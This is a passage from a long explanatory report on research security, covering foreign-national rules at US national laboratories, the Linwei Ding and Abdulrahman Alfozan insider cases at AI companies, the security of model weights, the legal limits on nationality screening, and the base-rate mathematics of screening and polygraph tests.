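The department adds a review for some unclassified subjects. Its Science and Technology Risk Matrix lists emerging research that it wants to protect but classification and export controls do not cover. If Argonne wanted to give the student a research post in a restricted field, the department's local office would first have to agree to pursue the request. The laboratory would then have to explain how his work would benefit the United States. Intelligence staff would vet him more deeply, and an under secretary or someone acting for one would decide.

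The matrix review does not apply to research under a user agreement at the civilian laboratories' user facilities, so the student could skip it for his X-ray experiment. The order also exempts access to information that is public or that scientists have documented plans to publish, unless the subject is sensitive. These exemptions keep much of open science out of the slowest reviews, but a visitor can still learn unpublished techniques while using a machine.

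### The ban on citizens of four countries

At the three weapons laboratories, the student would face a ban that Congress included in the fiscal 2025 defence act and that took effect on 15 April 2025. It bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas of facilities that directly support the NNSA's work there. It also covers nuclear weapons production plants and sites that support naval nuclear propulsion. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt, as are international nuclear inspectors and people in certain exchanges on nonproliferation and counterterrorism.

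The energy secretary can waive the ban for an individual. Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, the secretary must certify four things to Congress at least 30 days before admitting the person:

- the visit serves US national security interests;
- the visitor will see no classified or restricted data;
- the department has consulted other agencies about reducing the risks;
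- the background review found no previously unreported tie to the military or intelligence organisations of any of the four countries.

The fiscal 2026 defence act, signed in December 2025, moved the ban to a different part of the U.S. Code, according to notes in *10 U.S.C. § 6222*. The ban still applies to the same four countries and exempts permanent residents. The Energy Department's 2026 order is broader than the statute because it covers "any facility" of a weapons laboratory, not only those that directly support the NNSA. The difference matters for facilities used for both weapons and basic science. Ambrose (2024) reported in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* that Congress meant to let officials partition such sites, including the giant laser at Livermore's National Ignition Facility.

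Los Alamos withdrew physical and computer access from affected researchers. Its neutron science centre still accepts proposals from teams that include citizens of the four countries, but those members cannot visit the site or log in, according to LANSCE's *NDAA* notice. Keller's student could help design an experiment there, but his colleagues would have to run it.

The ban affected fairly few people. Shortly before it took effect, Los Alamos had about 100 people from the four countries, and Livermore had about 60 Chinese citizens without permanent residence, according to *DOE National Labs Describe Impacts from Trump Orders* (Zhang, 2025).

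Extending the ban to all 17 laboratories would affect far more people. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter from Tom Cotton and Mike Lee gives the department's figures for Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025: about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 employees. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' user facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. Adding these figures would not give the number of people, because one person can make several visits or use several machines. The senators did not say how many of the employees were permanent residents, whom the present ban exempts.

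Cotton has wanted a wider ban for years. The Senate Intelligence Committee unanimously approved one in 2024, but Congress adopted the narrower version. His next attempt, the U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), or GATE Act, went to committee in March 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026), a draft from July 2026, would cover all 17 laboratories and add Cuba to the list of countries. It too would exempt permanent residents.

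The draft's waiver would be easier to use than the present one in one respect. The energy secretary could tell Congress up to 30 days after granting the waiver, instead of 30 days before admitting the visitor. To grant a waiver, the secretary would have to consult the department's intelligence chief and a senior FBI official and certify that the benefits outweighed the risks.

### Strider's count of Los Alamos scientists in China

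Much of the concern about the laboratories involves what scientists do after they leave. In September 2022 the Utah company Strider Technologies reported in *The Los Alamos Club* that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021 had gone to China to do research. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and 13 of those had joined Chinese talent programmes. According to Strider, some alumni worked on hypersonic missiles, drones, submarines or warheads that penetrate deep underground.

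Strider's analysts traced careers through public documents, which other researchers can check. But the company sells intelligence about state-backed theft and recruitment, so it profits when customers think the threat is large. Strider's count also averages fewer than five people a year, and the company did not compare it with the number of Chinese scientists who worked at Los Alamos and stayed in the United States.

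The Energy Department replied that it had since strengthened its vetting and banned staff from risky talent programmes. Others pointed out that most of the conduct Strider described appeared to be legal. Strider did not show that any of the 162 had taken classified information with them. Its findings are better evidence that China recruited people with useful expertise than that it placed agents in the laboratory. The recruitment was still a loss if their training helped China build weapons, but screening for spies would not have prevented it.

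### Where the system fails in practice

Auditors have repeatedly found that the laboratories did not follow their own procedures. In 1997 GAO found that Los Alamos and Sandia had obtained background checks on only about 5% of visitors from sensitive countries. Some visitors with suspected links to foreign intelligence had entered without a check. The current order requires checks before visitors from sensitive countries start work, with limited exceptions, including some users of civilian facilities.

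In 2023 GAO reported that the department had still not put in place seven required measures for its insider-threat programme, which it set up in 2014, even though independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. The department had split responsibility for the programme between offices. It had also not made clear what its contractors had to do, which is a serious weakness because they employ most of the laboratories' staff.

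Lobsenz reported that Inspector General Friedman was concerned about one NNSA laboratory letting researchers from supposedly low-risk countries bring in their own laptops. A rule based on nationality would miss a visitor from a friendly country who was working for someone else.

The DOE Office of Inspector General (2025) did not substantiate an allegation that the weapons laboratories were breaking export rules by publishing research. Its review focused on four papers, three from Los Alamos and one from Livermore, so it provides little evidence about the thousands of others.

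Dabbar's main complaint was that headquarters had delegated too many decisions to the laboratories. He said he had heard that a Chinese employee could recommend letting in a group from China. Heinrich asked him for specific examples. The 2026 order addresses part of Dabbar's complaint by requiring US citizens to approve all access and barring nationals of risk countries from hosting one another. Dabbar also wanted under secretaries to approve every such visit personally, but the order reserves that level of review mainly for restricted subjects.

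### Should the laboratories admit scientists from rival countries?

Supporters of exclusion argue that a visitor's good intentions may not matter. Chinese law can compel citizens to help the state's intelligence services, and Beijing can pressure their relatives at home. Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer, told the senators that open publication doesn't remove the danger, because thieves often want the data and know-how that papers leave out. Cotton said the exchange is also one-sided, since more than 8,000 of the roughly 40,000 foreign citizens with access to the laboratories in fiscal 2023 were Chinese or Russian, while American scientists get no comparable access.

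Dabbar said that during his tenure officials had found many people at the laboratories working for China, some of them on joint nuclear weapons work. If true, this is the strongest evidence for a ban, but he gave no names or details in the open hearing. But according to Zhang, the heads of Argonne, Idaho and Livermore told a House committee that month that they had had no confirmed espionage cases in recent history. The head of Los Alamos said its cases had generally involved classified information, which foreign nationals cannot see. Neither account is conclusive, because Dabbar may have been counting undisclosed jobs as well as spying, and the theft of unclassified know-how is hard to confirm.

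Defenders of the laboratories also argue that a ban would keep out talented scientists. Heinrich noted that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who helped build the first atomic bomb, came from countries the United States was then fighting. Cotton replied that he did not object to naturalised citizens or permanent residents. But many scientists come as students or visitors years before they qualify for permanent residence, so a ban would turn away some who could later have qualified.

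A ban on foreign citizens is easiest to justify at the weapons laboratories, where a single leak could do great damage and the ban affected few people. It is harder to justify at a civilian X-ray source, where most users intend to publish and officials can restrict sensitive projects separately. Such a ban also would not have stopped Lee, an American who had permission to use the files he copied.

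## How do AI companies look for employees who work for someone else?

AI companies hold unpublished work that foreign governments want, and most of the people who handle it have never needed a clearance. Each company decides whom to hire, what each employee can open and how closely to watch them. Companies have some advantages over universities, since they own the laptops, run the networks and can dismiss an engineer the same day. But the people best placed to copy something valuable usually need it for their work, which was also the problem Los Alamos had with Wen Ho Lee.

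### What an insider could take

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. The weights are an obvious target, but they are large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that store the model to ten megabits a second, a thief would need more than 18 days to copy it over the network.

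Training methods can be tiny by comparison. Suppose a company spends months and dozens of failed runs learning that one kind of data helps only when it is added near the end of training and in the right proportion. That finding fits into two sentences and a percentage, so an engineer can hear it in a meeting and repeat it in another country without opening a file. Knowing which approaches failed also helps a rival, because it can skip those experiments.

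Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that such methods were the more urgent thing to protect. He estimated that stealing them could be worth as much to a rival as a computing cluster ten times larger. The companies' hiring supports the general point, since they pay heavily for people who know how a competitor trains its models. California law voids most agreements not to join a competitor, so engineers regularly and legally take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, even though their former employer can forbid them to use its secrets.

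| What an insider could take | Form | What makes theft harder | How an insider might still do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A very large set of files | Few people with access; slow outgoing connections | Misuse authority over the storage system |
| Chip and data-centre designs | Thousands of pages | Download limits and logs | Copy the text into another program, or photograph the screen |
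| Training methods | A few sentences, or some code | Telling only the people who need them | Remember them |
| Plans and business deals | Conversations | Controlling who enters the room | Attend the meeting, or hide a microphone |

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, took designs from Google. He joined the company as a software engineer in May 2019 and began copying files three years later, when an early-stage Chinese company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). By April 2023 he had moved more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

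The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, and a network card that carries data between machines. They also covered the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Someone with these documents would still have to train a model, but would know much more about how to build the data centre for it.

Prosecutors laid out the sequence of events in their March 2024 indictment.

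| Date | What Ding did | What Google could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| From May 2022 | Pasted text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to his own account | A year of uploads in its network records |
| June 2022 | Received an offer from a Beijing start-up to be its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month | Little, because the offer came by private email |
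| October 2022 to March 2023 | Stayed in China and met investors for the start-up | A five-month stay abroad |
| By May 2023 | Founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan | A second job he had not reported |
| 24 November 2023 | Presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | His appearance at the event |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files while in China | The upload, which Google did detect |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | Had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building in the United States | A badge in one country and its owner in another |

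When a Google investigator questioned Ding about the December upload, he replied that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted any company material he had. He resigned on 26 December. According to the Justice Department's account of the trial, he downloaded the stolen files to his personal computer less than two weeks before resigning, so he made that copy after signing the statement.

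Google finally caught him after learning on 29 December that he had presented in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Its staff locked his laptop, searched his older network activity and found uploads going back nineteen months. They also checked camera footage and saw the colleague using his badge.

Google therefore had much of the evidence long before anyone put it together. Its records of uploads, logins and badge scans each looked unremarkable on their own, and passing the material through Apple Notes helped Ding avoid the software that monitors for company files leaving the network. Much of this is obvious only in hindsight, since many honest engineers save notes as PDFs and visit family abroad for months. Google's handling of the December interview is harder to excuse, because it had already caught him sending files from China to a personal account, and searching that week for earlier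 uploads would have shown that his explanation was false.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. To show that he meant to help the Chinese government, prosecutors pointed to his investor presentations, which cited national AI policy, and to his application to a Shanghai talent programme in late 2023. They also said he intended to assist two state-controlled entities.

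On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the government, Reuters reported. He let the theft convictions stand. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Ding has since been sentenced to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Because the jury had already found him guilty of espionage, an appeals court could restore those verdicts without a new trial.

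In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in significant amounts of the five entities' equity or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law behind the sanctions covers those who knowingly benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets, whether or not a foreign government is involved. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

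As the rulings stand, Ding is a convicted thief who hid two outside jobs, but prosecutors have not proved that he was a recruited insider. Google would have had the same reason to stop him either way.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, worked as an engineer at OpenAI from July 2025. Prosecutors have charged him only with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, not with espionage or trade-secret theft. He denies the charge, and no court has convicted him.

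On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested after hiding recording device in conference room* reports that the recorder was the size of a thumb and could connect to a camera. OpenAI asked its own AI models what the device was, according to Bonifacic's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

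Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near it on several dates, although prosecutors say he had no authority to enter or join meetings there. They allege that he went in on 5 October and seemed to look behind the television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that he left a bag in another room the same day, and that security staff opened it and found his wallet, identification and a similar recorder. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

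Prosecutors also say that before the recorder appeared, he used a workplace productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. Anyone arranging a meeting might ask the same questions, though they look incriminating alongside the recorder. Gioino (2026) reported in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* that, according to the FBI, he planned the recording with that chatbot. If so, OpenAI could not have detected the planning by monitoring his own work accounts.

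The evidence about Saudi Arabia is more ambiguous. Prosecutors say a member of the royal family frequently exchanged WhatsApp messages with Alfozan in 2025 and 2026 and tried to recruit him for a job on a planned Saudi AI project. In May the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets his wife and infant son used to leave the country in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

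These contacts could have been meant to cultivate a source, but they could equally have been meant to recruit a well-paid engineer for a country that wants an AI industry. Prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They added that the investigation might lead to further serious charges.

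Federal magistrate judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan to stay in jail as a flight risk. By November the defence could argue that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over and said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of conversations recorded at OpenAI throughout September, many touching on possible trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). If the prosecutors are right, much of the recording took place before anyone installed the device behind the television.

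On 24 November Tse allowed Alfozan to leave jail on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and await trial at his home in Millbrae, south of San Francisco, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). Jury selection should begin on 20 January 2027.

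DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers responded to the case by calling for tighter controls on what AI companies' staff can access. According to prosecutors, OpenAI's rules already barred Alfozan from those meetings. The weakness was in controlling entry, because a rule about who may enter a room does little if the employees it excludes can still walk in.

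### Limiting what one employee can reach

A company can first look for such employees when hiring, by checking an applicant's identity, degrees, former jobs and criminal record. Unlike a national laboratory vetting a foreign visitor, it usually cannot ask intelligence agencies what they know about the person. An ordinary background check would probably have found nothing against Ding in 2019, three years before he began stealing.

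Companies therefore also limit what people can do once they join. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI described giving staff access only to what their work requires, often for a limited time. More than one person must approve access to the storage that holds research model weights. The research network can send data only to approved internet addresses.

Anthropic published a similar account in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections for its new model Claude Opus 4. It said it had more than 100 security controls. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and employees' computers run only approved software. The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, this limit makes them harder to steal.

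Under two-person approval, an engineer requests access and gives a reason, a colleague decides whether to grant it, and the system records both names. A thief then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague, and Ding had a colleague who was willing to scan his badge for him. Carelessness is the more likely failure, because someone who approves thirty requests a week may stop reading them.

Companies rely on compartments to protect methods and plans by limiting who hears about a project. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff working on one model had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a second Financial Times investigation, which reported that by November 2026 OpenAI had physical "tented spaces", turnstiles,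 and separate areas for private and public meetings. It also reported that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other employees cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Of these measures, only compartments directly protect an idea someone can memorise, but they make it harder for researchers to solve problems by talking to people on other projects. A team that doesn't know what other teams have tried may repeat their failures, and safety staff may struggle to examine a project they aren't allowed to know about.

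### Watching what employees do

Insider-risk monitoring at a company usually starts with software that records which files people open, where they log in and what they copy. The software compares this activity with the person's past behaviour or with that of colleagues in similar jobs. It scores unusual activity and passes the highest-scoring cases to a person, who looks for an innocent explanation before asking the employee.

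Suspicious behavior is hard to distinguish from normal work in AI research, because engineers routinely move enormous files between machines, start jobs at night and read code written by other teams. A useful system has to look for combinations of actions, such as an employee opening designs unrelated to her work, sending documents to a private account and then resigning. HRL Laboratories caught Chenguang Gong within weeks of when he first copied files, while Google took nineteen months to find most of Ding's uploads. The two cases are only roughly comparable, because Gong moved thousands of files to portable drives and Ding disguised his files as notes.

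To run these programmes, the companies have hired people who did similar work for the government. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Anthropic has hired from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, according to Constantin. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

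Former counterintelligence officers know how a foreign intelligence service approaches someone and whom to call at the FBI. They can warn staff that a flattering invitation may be the first step in recruiting them. But the companies have published no figures on how many thefts their monitoring has stopped or how many employees it has wrongly suspected, so outsiders can't tell how well it works.

Some pressure on staff never appears in a log. Constantin also cites an affair at Nvidia and a Russian whom prosecutors have charged with stalking employees of Palantir, the data-analysis company. Ali Alzabarah, the Twitter engineer accused of helping Saudi Arabia, wrote privately about his father's problem while he was opening users' data. An engineer who is being followed or threatened needs someone at work she can tell without fearing for her job. Employees will report few foreign contacts if their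 company treats every report as an admission of guilt.

### Applicants with false identities

Some job applicants already work for an undisclosed employer. Anthropic warned investors about them in the securities filing it made before its stock-market listing in November 2026. Constantin reported that the company wrote it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. In that sentence, Anthropic didn't give a number, name a government or say whether any of them got a job.

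North Korea runs the best-documented scheme of this kind. Its workers apply for remote technology jobs under stolen or invented identities. An accomplice in the United States receives the company laptop and keeps it running at a local address, often with dozens of others in what investigators call a laptop farm. The worker controls the laptop from abroad and sends most of the salary to the regime.

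In July 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 described hiring one of them as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The man passed four video interviews. His background check found no problems because he was using a real American's identity. He had used AI tools to alter a stock photograph for his application. KnowBe4's security software raised an alarm when he began loading malware onto his new laptop. Staff cut off the machine that evening, and the company said he had obtained no data.

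Most North Korean workers who get jobs at American companies seem to want wages, but they have the same access as any other employee. In June 2025 the Justice Department said they had obtained jobs at more than 100 such companies. It alleged that one scheme had led to the theft of export-controlled data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. In December 2025 Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. That count may include some innocent people.

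Applicants using false identities are easier to stop than honest employees who later change sides. A background check can confirm that a person exists, but the company must also confirm that the applicant is that person. It can meet new staff in person, compare them with their documents, and hand them their laptops. These checks apply to every applicant, so the company does not have to guess anyone's loyalty from a name or birthplace.

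### Threats the companies do not claim to stop

Anthropic has been unusually specific about the limits of its protections. The standard it introduced in May 2025 was meant to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, from stealing model weights. About a week earlier, the company had changed its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the standard, meaning employees who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request more access. The policy also excluded state-compromised insiders.

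Critics complained that Anthropic had weakened its security standard just before it had to meet it. The company's defenders could answer that admitting a limit is more useful than promising something no one can deliver. Both arguments have merit, but the exclusion covers the people this kind of security most needs to address, since a foreign service would want to recruit someone with lasting access.

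In its 2026 filing, Anthropic also told investors that state-backed actors and competitors might pressure staff after they join. Companies have a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong in these filings, so the warning is not evidence that anyone has been pressured. It does confirm that the company doesn't consider careful hiring enough.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described five levels of security. They concluded that companies could not yet reach the fifth, which would withstand the most capable states' highest-priority operations, and would need government help to do so. They recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting far fewer people read them. Their study is about weights, so a company that followed every recommendation would still have to protect the methods its researchers know.

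### Nationality screening

Because Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi, some people conclude that AI companies should keep foreign citizens away from their most valuable work. Like supporters of bans at the national laboratories, they worry that Beijing can force even loyal employees to cooperate.

Such a rule would badly hurt the companies. MacroPolo, a research group that studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers working at US institutions earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The measure is imperfect because it includes researchers at universities as well as companies and treats the country of someone's first degree as their origin. Many of those who studied in China are now American citizens or permanent residents.

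The National Foundation for American Policy, which supports immigration, found in 2023 that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of 43 leading American AI companies. International students made up about 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields. A company that excluded foreign-born staff would lose many of its best researchers, and some would take their knowledge to China without needing to steal anything.

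US law also limits how companies can screen applicants. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status.

| A company's rule | How US law generally treats it |
|---|---|
| Reject applicants born in China | Illegal |
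| Hire only US citizens | Illegal, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it |
| Decline to sponsor work visas | Legal, if the company applies the rule whatever the applicant's national origin |
| Ask everyone in a sensitive job about outside work and foreign payments | Legal, if the company treats the answers consistently |
| Obtain an export licence before showing controlled technology to a foreign employee | Required |

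Companies can break these rules while trying to obey another law. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export-control checks discriminated against non-citizens, for example by demanding foreign passports from permanent residents. The department accepted that GM had to know who needed a licence, but objected to the company using those checks to decide who could start work and which documents they had to show.

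A nationality rule would also work unevenly as a security measure. A rule against Chinese citizens would have excluded Ding but not Alfozan, whose country is an American partner. Gong and Lee would both have passed a test of US citizenship. The number of innocent people such a rule would exclude for each thief depends on how rare thieves are. Asking everyone with access to sensitive work about their outside jobs would more directly address what went wrong at Google, although Ding would probably have lied.

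### Should AI researchers need clearances?

Aschenbrenner proposed in *Situational Awareness* that researchers on the most advanced systems should eventually need security clearances and work in rooms built for handling secrets. The government would then vet them, using records that no company can see. It could also punish leaks more severely than an employer can.

In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, Anthropic asked more narrowly for faster security clearances for some industry staff, so that intelligence agencies could warn companies about specific threats. These warnings would help a security team learn that a foreign service was approaching its engineers, and most researchers could still work without a clearance.

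Requiring a security clearance for every researcher would change the companies far more. The government normally grants clearances only to US citizens, so the requirement would effectively bar noncitizens, including many of the researchers in MacroPolo's count. Companies would also need a government sponsor to obtain clearances, and new hires might wait months before they could start. The vetting is also fallible. Ji Chaoqun passed the Army's, and Lee held a clearance when he copied the weapons codes.

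A company could require clearances only for the few people who administer the systems that hold model weights. The case for this is stronger than for requiring them more widely, because any one of these people could do great damage and the company would need to replace fewer staff. It would do little to protect training methods, which hundreds of researchers may need to know.

### Catching thieves without silencing critics

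Employees also take information out of AI companies to report wrongdoing. In a download log, a researcher who copies test results because she believes her company has hidden a danger may look just like someone who copies them for a competitor. The two differ in what they take, who receives it and why, and monitoring software records only part of that.

The law protects some of these disclosures. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret liability when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or other breach of the law. Since January 2026, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has protected employees responsible for assessing serious safety risks when they report certain dangers to the authorities or inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal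 reporting channel. Neither law gives a general right to send confidential files to a journalist.

Staff have reason to worry about how companies use secrecy. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised, dropped the threat and released former staff from the agreements. The agreements did nothing to stop spies, who would be unlikely to criticise their employer in public.

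Aschenbrenner's departure shows how the two purposes can become confused. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He said the company accused him of leaking because he had shared a document he considered harmless with outside researchers. He also said it had earlier formally warned him for sending board members a memo about OpenAI's weak protection against foreign spies. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed many of his claims about its work. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who believe his version may decide not to report a security hole.

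A company can reduce this risk by writing down what its monitoring is for. It can search for bulk copying, hidden recorders and transfers to private accounts without searching for messages to regulators. It can also require a lawyer from outside the security team to approve any inquiry into an employee who has recently filed a complaint. These limits might occasionally delay an investigation into a thief who has filed one. But colleagues are often the first to notice that someone is never at his desk or has asked a friend to scan his badge, and they are more likely to report it if they trust the people who handle reports.

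## How many innocent people would a screening programme accuse?

Every way of screening staff, from a search of their publications to a lie-detector test, misses some recruited insiders and flags some innocent people, who are called false positives. When insiders are rare, even a very accurate screen flags far more innocent people than guilty ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of a country's 100,000 researchers are recruited insiders. A screen flags 90% of the insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which is probably better than any real screen could manage. It would flag 18 insiders and about 1,000 innocent researchers, so fewer than 2% of the people flagged would be guilty.

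The general formula is:

share of flagged people who are guilty = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, the share of screened people who are guilty. The test flags a share s of guilty people and a share f of innocent people. In the example, b is 0.0002, s is 0.9 and f is 0.01, so the share of flagged people who are guilty is about 0.018.

### A second test

Investigators can test the 1,018 people again. If the second test has the same error rates and is independent of the first, it flags 16 of the 18 remaining insiders and 10 of the 1,000 innocent people. About 62% of those 26 people are guilty. The two rounds of testing have missed four of the original 20 insiders, and ten innocent people have failed both tests.

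Two tests are independent if an innocent person who fails the first is no more likely than any other innocent person to fail the second. Two searches of the same publication record are not independent. Suppose one program compares authors' addresses with their disclosure forms, and another does the same with the funders they thank. If a database has merged Anna Keller, the fictional battery chemist, with a namesake in Shanghai, both programs will flag her because of the same mistake. If half of the innocent people who fail the first test also fail the second, about 500 of them will be flagged by both, alongside the 16 insiders, and only about 3% of the people flagged by both will be guilty.

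Both searches would also miss an insider whose papers show no foreign tie. A better second test would use different evidence, such as a contract, payment records or logs of copied files.

### The base rate nobody knows

The result depends heavily on how many insiders there are. This table keeps the same invented error rates and changes only that number.

| Guilty people per 100,000 | Innocent people flagged for each guilty one | Guilty share after one test | Guilty share after two independent tests |
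|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 556 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 20 | 56 | 2% | 62% |
| 200 | 6 | 15% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 65% | 99% |

The last row is closer to a search for undisclosed ties, which are much more common than recruited insiders. Software that is reasonably good at finding unreported jobs can therefore be very poor at finding spies. The base rate is also higher among people already under suspicion, which helps explain why most of the cases NIH took to institutions involved serious violations.

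Nobody has measured the base rate of recruited insiders in research. Court records can't supply it, because they omit everyone who was never caught. Margaret Lewis (2021), a law professor at Seton Hall University, stressed in *What We Know—and Know We Don't Know* how much remains unclear about economic espionage linked to China.

A national survey may narrow the gap a little. *Rice to lead first national research security survey* reports that NSF is paying a Rice University team to ask American researchers whether they have encountered coercion, deception, intellectual property theft or inappropriate rewards. Tam Dao, one of the team's leaders and formerly the FBI's lead agent on many investigations of foreign influence in universities, says the country lacks an understanding of the problem's "actual depth and breadth".

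People may not answer such questions honestly, so the team will use a version of the crosswise model. In its usual form, respondents see a sensitive question beside a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in the first three months of the year. They report only whether their two answers are the same or different. Nobody can tell how any one person answered the sensitive question, but analysts know roughly what share of mothers were born in those months and can calculate the overall share of respondents who would say yes to it. The survey will measure how often researchers encounter these tactics, but it won't count those who agreed to spy. It may also miss some encounters, because a researcher may not realise that a friendly host was an intelligence officer.

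### What the polygraph study found

The polygraph is the screening method with the best-documented limits. It records reactions such as changes in heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The Energy Department's use of it on laboratory staff prompted a review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies.

The reviewers worked out what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. They assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person 90% of the time. An agency can choose how strong a reaction counts as a failure, and the table shows two choices.

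| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Spies as a share of all who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Lenient, to spare loyal staff | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |

The strict setting puts about 200 loyal employees under suspicion for every spy it catches, while the lenient setting misses most spies. The reviewers thought real polygraph screening would do worse than this.

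The same test looks much better in a criminal investigation. If half the suspects are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on how the test is set. Detectives who have come to trust the polygraph in such cases could easily expect too much of it when screening laboratory staff. Questions about a particular crime are also clearer than the question of whether someone has ever revealed a secret, which an honest person may be unsure how to answer.

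The evidence behind even these figures was weak. The reviewers found almost no direct evidence about screening. Most of the 57 studies they used involved mock crimes, in which volunteers had little to lose by failing the test. Truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or believe the examiner already suspects them, which is a serious drawback when testing Chinese-born scientists whom colleagues regard with suspicion. Spies can also train to control their reactions.

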